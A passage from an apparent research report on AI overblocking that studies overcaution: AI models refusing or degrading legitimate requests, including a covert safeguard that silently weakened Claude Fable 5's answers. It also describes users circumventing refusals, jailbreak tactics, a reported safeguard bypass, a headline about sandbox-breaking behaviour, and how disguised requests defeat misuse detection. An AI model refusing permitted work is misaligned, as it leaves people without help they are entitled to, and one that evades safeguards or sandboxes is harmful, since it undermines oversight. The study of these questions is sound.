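The explanations clearly raised satisfaction when there were two refusals, but the smaller gain with four was not statistically significant. Unexplained refusals scored 1.2 in both groups, which is so close to the bottom of the scale that the ratings can't show whether a fourth unexplained refusal annoys people more than a first.

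Participants in the four-refusal group probably liked even the early refusals less, perhaps because they came closer together, although chance may account for part of the gap. The drop is too large to have come only from explanations becoming less effective by the third or fourth refusal. If the first two of the four explained refusals had scored 1.91, the last two would have had to average 0.91 to bring the mean down to 1.41, and the lowest possible score was 1.

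Two refusals in 18 (11%) is also a high rate for most real traffic. It is close to the 12% in the student cyber-defence competition, so the "infrequent" refusals in this experiment would count as overblocking in practice.

After the last question, participants rated the chatbot's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they would use it in future. Their answers did not differ significantly between the five groups, one of which had seen no refusals. However, participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the chatbot that never refused about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than the ones that did.

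Nahar and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of AI refusals in general, such as whether they found them frustrating or saw them as a failure. Explanations made these attitudes less negative, and the benefit did not depend significantly on the number of refusals. A provider that refuses often might therefore still benefit from explaining its refusals. This measure was exploratory, however, and the result needs to be replicated.

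These refusals cited a lack of knowledge rather than a safety concern. They didn't accuse participants of anything, so participants had little to resent. Participants couldn't rephrase a question, try another chatbot or disguise a request. Unlike many explanations on Reddit, the reasons given also didn't hint at how to succeed next time. The experiment therefore provides evidence about annoyance but no direct evidence about circumvention.

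### Partial help

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied refusals on safety grounds. They gave 480 people a series of requests together with a motive to imagine. One participant might ask for classic jokes in order to compile a light-hearted book, and another might ask for the same jokes in order to offend people. Each participant then judged eight prepared answers, for a total of 3,840 judgments. The answers were of five kinds:

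- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered safer, related material
- partial help, meaning general information without details that anyone could act on
- a full answer

Partial help reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and refusals that gave a reason or an alternative fell in between. Participants liked full answers best whatever motive they had been given, and the motive had almost no effect on their ratings. Whether the answer matched their expectations mattered most.

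Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a block was legitimate. Participants who were imagining a harmful motive and received a refusal reacted more negatively than those who were imagining a harmless motive and received one. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people also preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A provider that adjusted its safeguards to please users would end up helping more people with harmful requests and giving more false answers. (Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in role, and someone who only pretends to want offensive jokes loses nothing when a chatbot withholds them.)

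Partial help may succeed partly because people don't notice that anything is missing. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer that never says it is refusing. A nurse who receives one may conclude that the chatbot knows no more. She then has no reason to rephrase her question honestly or complain, and she might act on incomplete advice. A fallback with a notice at least tells her that a safeguard intervened. None of the five answers gave partial help while stating what it left out, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if the chatbot disclosed the omission.

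Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and only 4% of the responses gave partial help. Most models usually justified a refusal by calling the request harmful or wrong instead of citing their provider's rules, which placed the blame on the user. That wording suits someone who wants to hurt people, but a student trying to defend a server would have more reason to feel accused by it than anyone in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. However, the study used only harmful requests, and models may word wrongful refusals more gently.

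Earlier work also found that people dislike curt refusals. According to Nahar and colleagues, Wester and colleagues (2024) tested several styles of refusal on about 105 people, who found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's share of wins from 36% to 8%. Such votes show a strong preference, but not what the voters would have done next if they had needed the answer.

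### What users say they have done

About a quarter of regular chatbot users in one British survey said they had tried to get past a refusal. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in June and July 2024, all of whom used a chatbot at least weekly. They asked whether participants had ever tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first intentionally refused. 231 said yes, and about half of those had tried more than once.

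Only 351 participants reported ever meeting a refusal, and about two thirds of them had tried to get past one. If that share held elsewhere, a provider that refused more people would soon have many more people trying to get past its refusals. But the participants who had met refusals may have been unusual, because people who like testing a chatbot's limits will run into more of them.

Participants could give more than one reason. Of the 231, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted particular information. Someone could have either of the first two reasons without a grievance or a legitimate need. The 120 who wanted information, about 13% of the whole sample, are the most comparable to wrongly blocked users, but some may have wanted information that the policy rightly withheld.

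In their survey, Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly as attempting to overcome a system's built-in limitations. Honest rephrasing fits that definition, so a nurse who truthfully explained her purpose and asked again would have to report jailbreaking. One participant reported jailbreaking because the chatbot had misunderstood the request and "I was doing nothing wrong," and another because they needed a gory scene for a book. Either might have corrected a misunderstanding or invented a cover story, but Grosse and Ebert did not ask which.

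A quarter is therefore more of an upper limit on deliberate circumvention in this sample than an estimate. It could still miss some people, such as those who did not want to admit to circumvention or who disguised their requests from the start and never saw a refusal. No newer survey seems to have used a more precise question, although models and safeguards have changed a great deal since 2024.

### What chat logs show

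Kireyev used two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to estimate whether a refusal makes people stop. These logs do not depend on what people admit. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the answer is, so simply comparing refused and answered conversations would mislead. Kireyev instead compared conversations with nearly identical prompts, so that the refusal was the main systematic difference between them. Such comparisons are possible because models' responses vary by chance. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, received one request for a cartoon episode ten times, refused it nine times and answered it once.

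When Koala-13B, an early open model, refused people's prompts, they were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message than people who received an answer. After Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. With the same version of GPT-4o, the reduction was 7.6 points among general users but 2.9 among users selected for riskier prompts, so the reaction depends on the users as well as the model.

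*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) traced how WildChat users revised their requests for stories. When a prompt could be matched to an earlier version, the earlier version came from a different conversation 94% of the time. Some of the people who seem to leave after a refusal may therefore have opened a new chat and tried again, but Kireyev's method would count them as lost.

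One group that behaved differently was about 10,000 users of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose prompts a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. When they wrote again after a refusal, 78% of their messages repeated or escalated the refused request, mostly by repeating it rather than disguising it. Tactics typical of jailbreaks appeared in 17.3% of messages sent after a refusal, compared with 4.6% of those sent after an answer.

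The gap between 17.3% and 4.6% does not establish that refusals cause circumvention, because Kireyev did not adjust it for the content of the prompts. People who were already using jailbreaks may have received more refusals. In one example from the log, a user sent the same well-known jailbreak twice and the model refused it once. Kireyev also does not know how many of these users were legitimate. Both collections come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and people testing the models.

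Refusals also seem to be a minor irritation for most people in these logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined samples from the same two collections and found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses. Users gave feedback mainly on poor answers. Among users who are rarely refused, resentment of refusals can explain only a little of the dissatisfaction with chatbots, although a virologist's experience may be very different.

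Some users may use an AI system less over time. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* links replies in which ChatGPT stated its limitations to lower later use, but these replies were not safety refusals.

### Unapproved AI at work

Much larger surveys cover employees who use AI in ways their employer has not approved. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to the school's *Media and Events* page. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. The main results for employees who used AI were:

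| Behaviour | Share of employees who use AI |
|---|---|
| Use free public AI tools for work | 70% |
| Use AI tools that the employer provides | 42% |
| Have used AI in ways that break the employer's policy | 44% |
| Have avoided revealing that they used AI | 61% |

Giving employees approved AI tools does not stop them from using others. Dynamic Business reports a Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers in early 2026, in which 88% of employees whose company gave them AI also used personal AI tools for work, mainly to save time. Rates differ between sectors and surveys. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use unsanctioned tools.

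The figures show that breaking rules on AI use can be common among people with ordinary jobs and no wish to cause harm. But these are employers' rules, which often exist to protect confidential data. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI in 2023 after staff uploaded source code to a public chatbot. An employee who does that breaks a policy even though no safeguard blocked her. The published results do not show how many people used a personal tool because the approved one had refused them.

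Many employees may not know that they are breaking a rule. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organisation, 41 of 65 staff knew of no AI policy, 18 were unclear about the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. If one of the other 59 broke the policy, that could hardly count as a loss of voluntary compliance, because people have to know a rule before they can stop accepting it.

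In interviews for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), some blind and low-vision software professionals whose employers had banned AI said they used it secretly, three of them on a personal laptop. They were reluctant to give up the productivity it gave them. One explained that during a meeting they could not press a series of buttons to find a colleague's message while everyone waited. Another participant, who sometimes has other employees reporting to them, had "turned a blind eye" to such use and expected to keep doing so.

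These employees knew the rule and had a strong, legitimate reason to break it. Like the hospital staff who shared passwords, they described breaking it to get work done, and a colleague with some authority tolerated it. The ban applied to them as intended, so it was not strictly a wrongful block. The interviews suggest that a blanket restriction can lead the people who need a tool most to break the rule, but there were too few interviews to show how common this is.

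### Which steps the evidence reaches

Most of the experimental evidence concerns the first step, in which legitimate users feel that a block is unfair. Even this evidence is indirect, because users can be dissatisfied with a block without feeling that it is unfair. Zheng and colleagues did ask whether answers were ethically appropriate, but participants' judgments depended more on the chatbot's behaviour than on the motive they had been given.

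None of these studies measured the second step, a fall in people's willingness to follow a usage policy when nobody is checking, or the fourth, the effect on detection. The British survey and Kireyev's logs cover part of the third step. They show that many users persist after a refusal and that some disguise their requests, but not that wrongful blocks caused the disguises or that anyone formed a habit. Public complaints, such as those about Claude Fable 5, cannot supply the missing evidence, because a user who has found a workaround has little reason to complain.

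### The missing experiment

To test the second and third steps, researchers would randomly assign people to different rates of wrongful blocking and record whether they later circumvented the safeguard. They could build an assistant that blocks permitted requests at random, at rates such as 0%, 2% or 20%. Changing a classifier's threshold would not be enough, because that would also change the number of correct blocks.

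They would pay participants to complete tasks with this assistant over six weeks. The policy could be artificial, such as a ban on revealing the endings of certain films, so that nobody practises on a real safeguard. Since the researchers would set the tasks, they would know each participant's true purpose. They could then distinguish honest rephrasing from an invented story, which Grosse and Ebert could not do. The experiment would have three stages:

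1. For two weeks, nobody receives a wrongful block. This identifies people who disguise requests out of curiosity or for fun.
2. For the next two weeks, each group receives wrongful blocks at its assigned rate. The researchers ask a random half of each group how fair the assistant is and how far they feel bound by its policy. (Asking everyone might itself change how people behave.)
3. For the last two weeks, the wrongful blocks stop. People who go on disguising permitted requests have formed something like a habit. The researchers also offer a small bonus for tasks that the policy forbids, to see whether people use their new skill against correct blocks.

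After a block, some participants in each group could receive a respectful explanation and others an immediate answer from a second model. Comparing the two would test the legitimacy account against the compliance budget.

The experiment would have to be larger than those on satisfaction. Suppose that 5% of participants with no wrongful blocks disguised a request in the last stage, compared with 10% of those who had met many. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two shares, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

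*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result is about 430 people per group, so a study with only two groups would need more participants than Nahar and colleagues had across all five of theirs. If the true shares were 5% and 7%, each group would need about 2,200 people.

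Participants might still disguise requests more readily than real users such as nurses or virologists, because they would not risk losing an account they depend on and might feel little obligation to obey a rule about film endings. Some would probably use another chatbot for the tasks, so researchers would have to ask about this or monitor it with their consent.

Kireyev's method offers a cheaper approximation. Researchers could find pairs of users who sent nearly the same harmless prompt, where only one was refused, by chance, and compare how both behaved over the following months. This would be difficult in WildChat, because the data identify users only by a scrambled internet address, which Deshmukh and colleagues found unreliable for following one person. A provider could use its account records instead, but it would have to judge from the text alone whether each later request was honest,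 the same judgment its safeguards sometimes get wrong.

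## Case report: the Claude Fable 5 safeguards in 2026

The release of Claude Fable 5 partly resembled the missing experiment, because Anthropic deliberately blocked many harmless requests, admitted this at launch, and then relaxed the safeguards in stages on known dates. But it did not assign the blocks at random, and it has published far more about the blocks than about how users responded.

### A cautious launch

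Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, which it gave only to a small group of security partners. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competing one. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

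The biology safeguard was the broadest. Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-funded attackers and the new models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

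Fable 5 therefore passed almost all biology questions, including those about symptoms and lab results, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic later explained that narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone. On this reasoning, biologists were no worse off than before, since they still had Opus 4.8. But they could feel unfairly treated, because programmers paying the same price got the new model for much more of their work.

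### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

At launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct fallbacks, so the share of sessions with a wrongful fallback must have been lower. It also counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with twenty.

The blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that a session can be a short chat or an agent's eight-hour job. Each step adds a small risk of a fallback, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task, so an agent is much more likely than a chat user to trigger at least one. Fallbacks also cluster by subject, so a biologist's agent might trigger one at almost every step while a programmer's might never trigger any.

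Outside testers triggered the safeguards more than 5% of the time, according to results collected in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes halfway through. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain far more advanced science than ordinary traffic, so the higher rates do not contradict Anthropic's average.

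The Vals AI results also show how much a fallback can reduce the effect of a block. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones, but 56% when Vals AI counted those as failures. The fallback was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, so a student who asked such questions there would have lost little. A developer who used Fable 5 through the programming interface without turning on the optional fallback would have received no answer to more than a third of the questions, and so would have had a much stronger reason to look for a workaround.

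### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that was designed to weaken its answers without notifying the user. It applied to *frontier model development*, the work of building the most advanced AI systems, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card passage that disclosed the safeguard. Flagged requests would stay with Fable 5, but Anthropic would make the model less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity.

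Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). The burden on those organisations could still have been heavy. The safeguard would have weakened 30% of their answers if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they were large customers that sent 1%.

The disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document, but AI researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported several reactions:

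- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model by hidden means.
- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research that it was hindering elsewhere.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.
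- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead a research effort at Anthropic, imagined the model telling an Alzheimer's researcher, "I'm becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part."

None of these comments describes a specific request that the safeguard interfered with. The critics were unlikely to know of one, because the safeguard was designed to leave no visible trace. Their comments are evidence of anger at a policy, which people can feel without having been wrongly blocked.

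Others were more sympathetic to the release overall. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had announced the month before that he was joining Anthropic, called it "super exciting" but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company would adjust them. Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton business school, praised the model's performance and did not dwell on the restrictions.

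On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did in cybersecurity and biology, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

### Why a visible safeguard may block more

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard because each notice shows whether a request triggered it, so the safeguard must be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, so a developer can aim it more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguards visible, it warned that users might see more false positives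 while it refined the classifiers.

The argument is plausible, but it probably overstates what secrecy achieves. Developers of rival models are best able to measure whether an answer is worse than it should be, while an academic with one project is much less likely to notice. Probing a visible safeguard also leaves a record in the provider's logs, which gives the provider another way to detect the probing.

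Secrecy also makes false positives harder to count. Users can complain about a mistaken notice, but if they get a poor answer and no notice, they will probably blame the model or their own question. Anthropic could have checked a sample of flagged requests itself, but it would have lost its users' help in finding mistakes.

Users who know that a hidden safeguard exists may suspect it even when it has done nothing. If 5% of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and the safeguard spoils another 0.03%, only about one poor answer in 170 is due to the safeguard, but users cannot tell which one.

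### The two versions and procedural fairness

The hidden version did worst on explanation and on the chance to be heard. The system card publicly disclosed that the safeguard existed, but individual users got no notice when it affected them. They therefore could not contest the decision, rephrase their request honestly or take it to another model. They might also have acted on the weakened answer, which is the same risk as with undisclosed partial help.

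Anthropic's neutrality was also in question, because it competes with some of the organisations whose work it was limiting. It replied in the system card that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing those terms avoided helping the people most willing to break them. A safeguard against biological weapons does not raise the same suspicion, because a worse answer for a nurse gives Anthropic no obvious advantage over competitors.

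Making the safeguard visible gave users notice of it, and the apology showed them some respect, but neither addressed the conflict of interest. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Visible notices could also be vague or easy to miss. Testers on Agents' Last Exam found that the system had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer.

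Users' public criticism changed the policy in a day, much faster than most appeals. But the critics included prominent researchers with large audiences, and a hospital pharmacist with the same complaint about the biology safeguard could not expect the same response.

The reversal could have helped test two of the theories about compliance, but Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone two days later. The change gave AI developers a fairer procedure but possibly more wrongful blocks, so their willingness to comply should have risen if legitimacy matters most and fallen if friction matters most.

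### The suspension in June

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

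Anthropic said weaker models could also produce everything the bypass revealed. The company still trained the stricter classifier described earlier, which stopped the technique but flagged routine coding and debugging more often. In its announcement, the company did not say how much more often this happened.

In this episode, circumvention led to wrongful blocking, whereas the claim about overblocking assumes that wrongful blocking leads to circumvention. Both could happen at once, because users who disguise requests may prompt a provider to tighten its classifier, and the extra wrongful blocks may then lead more users to disguise requests. Finding that the two rose together would therefore not show which came first.

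The suspension also makes it hard to compare users' behaviour before and after. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was suspended, which was too short to establish a baseline for normal use. It returned with a different cybersecurity classifier. Subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. Users who switched to a rival model that summer may have been tired of wrongful blocks, but they may also have needed a model that was available in June or cheaper in July.

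### Fewer blocks from August to November

Users still commonly complained about wrongful blocks after the model returned. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that overblocking had become a running joke and that blocks on harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions partway through a task. Even after the August update, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

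Anthropic then loosened the safeguards three times. The published figures measure different things:

| Month | Reduction | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| August | About 85% | Biology fallbacks in its tests, across its products |
| September | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5 |
| November | About 55% | All blocks in early testing on three products, Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1 |

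The August figure indicates how broad the original biology safeguard was. The published figures do not show whether the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did. If it does, at least 85% of the original fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

The update's effect on total fallbacks depends on the share that biology caused. If biology caused half of a product's fallbacks, the update would reduce the total by about 43%. If it caused a tenth, as might be the case in a coding tool, the total would fall by less than 9%, so a programmer could have noticed almost no improvement in August.

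Professional biologists also gained little. The update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 continued to send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic's September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the same 85% as a reduction in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In August, the figure was described as a reduction in all biology fallbacks. Both descriptions can be true only if nearly all the earlier fallbacks were for such harmless requests. If 10% had been for dual-use requests that the new classifier still blocks, an 85% drop overall would require a drop of about 94% in fallbacks on the harmless ones.

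The 60% figure for cybersecurity is similarly ambiguous. The announcement describes it first as a reduction in false positives and later as a reduction in interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Blocking vulnerability searches was correct under the old policy, so ending those blocks does not make the classifier more accurate.

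The comparison also uses the stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced in July as its baseline, so the reduction since launch was probably smaller than 60%. Independent evidence supports at least the direction of the change, since Fable 5.1 refused about half as many *GlobeBench* tasks as Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

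Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If there were no other kinds of block, an overall drop of 55% means that about three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. They still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

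The August and November figures together imply that biology blocks fell by about 91% from launch, since 15% of the original number remained and 40% of those then disappeared. This assumes the two tests are comparable. The drop is a large improvement for ordinary users in five months, although the counts include correct blocks.

### What users did

Complaints from researchers, developers and testers are the best-documented response. They seem to have had some influence, since Anthropic presented the changes to Fable 5.1 as an answer to customer feedback.

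Some users could apply for verified access. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its programme for life scientists and was preparing to admit more. It already ran a similar programme for cybersecurity, which it expanded in the autumn. Anthropic did not say in its September announcement how many people had applied or how many it had turned down, so it is unclear how many blocked users chose this route.

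The evidence that users switched to other products is thin. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He is well placed to notice this, but his company benefits when customers use several models. Users may also want to rely less on Claude without leaving it.

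Testers adapted openly, some by publishing separate scores with and without Opus 4.8's answers and others by searching the logs to find out which model had been used. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's rules called for keeping all prompts for 30 days. So not every user who avoided Fable 5 was reacting to a block.

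No public data appear to show that legitimate users circumvented Fable 5's safeguards more as wrongful blocks became common, or less as they became rarer. The bypass that Amazon found came from researchers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary customers. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, Stokel-Walker (2026) warned in June that companies might turn to weaker tools, Chinese models or workarounds that are harder to monitor. This was a prediction about the effects of the suspension, which had begun four days earlier, and not about mistakes by the classifiers.

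The lack of data is weak evidence against the claim, since Anthropic may have seen an increase in circumvention without publishing it. Circumvention may also have changed little, because the fallback left most blocked users in Anthropic's apps with less to gain from a workaround.

Anthropic's records could help settle the matter, because the two changes that summer affected different people. In July, programmers began to have more legitimate requests blocked, while the biology safeguard stayed broad. In August, people with everyday biology questions had far fewer blocked. If wrongful blocks cause circumvention, disguised requests should have risen among programmers in July relative to the biology group, and fallen in the biology group in August relative to programmers. The suspension and the new prices affected both groups, so comparing the groups would remove much of the effect of those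 events.

Such a comparison would probably have to use measurements Anthropic made at the time, because the company deletes business customers' Fable 5 traffic after 30 days in almost all cases. Unless it counted disguised requests in July and August, it may no longer be able to tell whether the people who sent them went back to asking openly.

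## What routine circumvention does to misuse detection

People who want an AI system's help with a crime have good reason to disguise their requests, so a provider might treat disguise as a warning sign. This works well while few other people disguise their requests. As more legitimate users do so, disguise becomes weaker evidence of bad intent and takes more work to follow up.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

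Security engineers met this problem earlier in intrusion detection systems, software that watches a computer network for signs of a break-in. Break-ins are so rare among the events on a network that even at a low false alarm rate, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance.

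The argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that someone is a misuser once the provider has seen her disguise a request:

P(misuse | disguise) = P(disguise | misuse) × P(misuse) / P(disguise)

P(misuse) is the *base rate*, the share of all users who are misusers. P(disguise) is the share of all users who disguise requests, whatever their purpose. The result is the *precision* of the warning sign, the share of flagged users who are misusers.

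Suppose that a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are misusers, and that 80 of the misusers disguise their requests. The provider detects every disguise and flags the user. These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on how many legitimate users do the same:

| Share of legitimate users who disguise requests | Legitimate users flagged | Misusers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
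| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 80 | 0.16% |

Even in the first row, more than nine in ten flagged users are legitimate. Reducing false alarms would raise precision more than catching more misusers would, which is Axelsson's point. Catching all 100 misusers instead of 80 would raise precision only to about 9%, while flagging 100 legitimate users instead of 1,000 would raise it to 44%.

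The *likelihood ratio*, P(disguise | misuse) / P(disguise | legitimate), measures how strongly a disguise points to misuse. Multiplying the prior odds of misuse by this ratio gives the odds after a disguise is observed. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.001, or 800, in the first row and 0.8 / 0.05, or 16, in the second. A disguise is evidence of misuse in both cases, but it raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 13 or 14 in the first and only about 1 in 626 in the second.

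Nobody knows which row is more accurate. In the British survey of regular chatbot users, about 13% had tried to get past a refusal because they wanted information, but some had probably just explained their requests more clearly. If a provider's software classifies honest rephrasing as disguise, it will flag these users too, and its precision will fall without any increase in circumvention.

The average may also understate the problem in some fields. Suppose that 2,000 of the million users are virologists, that half of them disguise requests, and that no other legitimate users do. The overall rate is still 0.1% and the likelihood ratio for all users is still 800. But among virologists the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, if misusers in that field disguise requests as often as misusers elsewhere. A disguised request would then be almost no evidence that a virologist is a misuser, even though a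 provider worried about biological weapons would most want to detect misuse by people with those skills.

### More flags for reviewers

Circumvention by legitimate users makes misusers harder to find, even though the same 80 are on the list in both rows. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged account, the shorter list takes 180 hours to check, and the longer one takes more than 8,300 hours, or about five years of one person's work. A team with only 180 hours could check about 2% of the longer list. If it picked accounts at random, it would expect to find fewer than two of the 80 misusers.

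AI reviewers could read the whole list. But if they mistook 1% of the legitimate users on it for misusers, they would accuse about 500 innocent people while finding at most 80 misusers.

Acting on every signal is wasteful when misusers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* therefore proposes "waiting-time" policies. One such policy is to act only after several signals from the same user. If each disguise were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16, three would have a combined ratio of 16³, or 4,096, and about 29% of users with three disguises would be misusers.

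That calculation fails once circumvention is a habit. A nurse who disguises all her medication questions is almost as certain as a misuser to send a third disguised request, so the third adds almost no evidence of misuse beyond the first. Waiting for more disguised requests helps a provider rule out people who disguised only one, but not people who do it every day, and it gives misusers more time.

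### Stated purposes and departures

A provider may also learn less from what users say about themselves. Suppose that 40% of legitimate users describe their project in detail but only 10% of misusers do, because convincing details are hard to invent. A detailed description then cuts the odds of misuse to a quarter of what they were. If the share of legitimate users who describe their projects falls to 10%, as it might after they see that stating their authorization leads to more refusals, a description no longer changes the odds, and those who still explain themselves honestly no longer benefit from it.

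Invented purposes have a similar effect. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If legitimate biologists also invent harmless-sounding projects because their real ones trigger the classifier, a reviewer who discovers a false story has weaker evidence of misuse.

Some legitimate users may instead leave for a tool that nobody monitors, such as an open model on their own computer. If four in five of the 50,000 legitimate users in the example left, the provider's precision would rise from 0.16% to about 0.8%. But the provider would no longer see requests from these users or from any misusers who left with them.

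Legitimate users who switch to an unmonitored tool can also make having it less suspicious. If only criminals used a certain model, an employer or police officer who found it on someone's computer would have reason to suspect that person. Once thousands of biologists use it for permitted work, finding it is much weaker evidence of misuse.

### Who uses Tor

How much the use of an evasion tool reveals about someone depends on who else uses it. Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, is a real example. It passes traffic through a chain of volunteer computers, none of which can link the user to the destination. Both dissidents and drug dealers use Tor, and according to *Infrastructural power*, a larger and more diverse crowd of users gives each user better protection, because observers find it hard to tell them apart.

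Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, estimated how many people used Tor for malicious purposes on an average day:

| Users | Share probably malicious |
|---|---|
| Worldwide | 6.7% |
| Countries classed as "free" | 7.8% |
| Countries classed as "not free" | 4.8% |

Lindner explains in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that the researchers counted visits to hidden services, sites that people can reach only through Tor, because they could not read people's intentions. Earlier studies had found that much of this traffic goes to illegal markets and images of child abuse. In repressive countries, a larger share of Tor users visited the ordinary web rather than hidden services.

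Tor use alone is therefore weaker evidence of malicious intent in a country where censorship gives ordinary people a reason to use it. By this measure, a Tor user in a free country is about 1.6 times as likely to be malicious as one in a censored country. The difference is modest, and even in free countries more than nine in ten users were probably not malicious.

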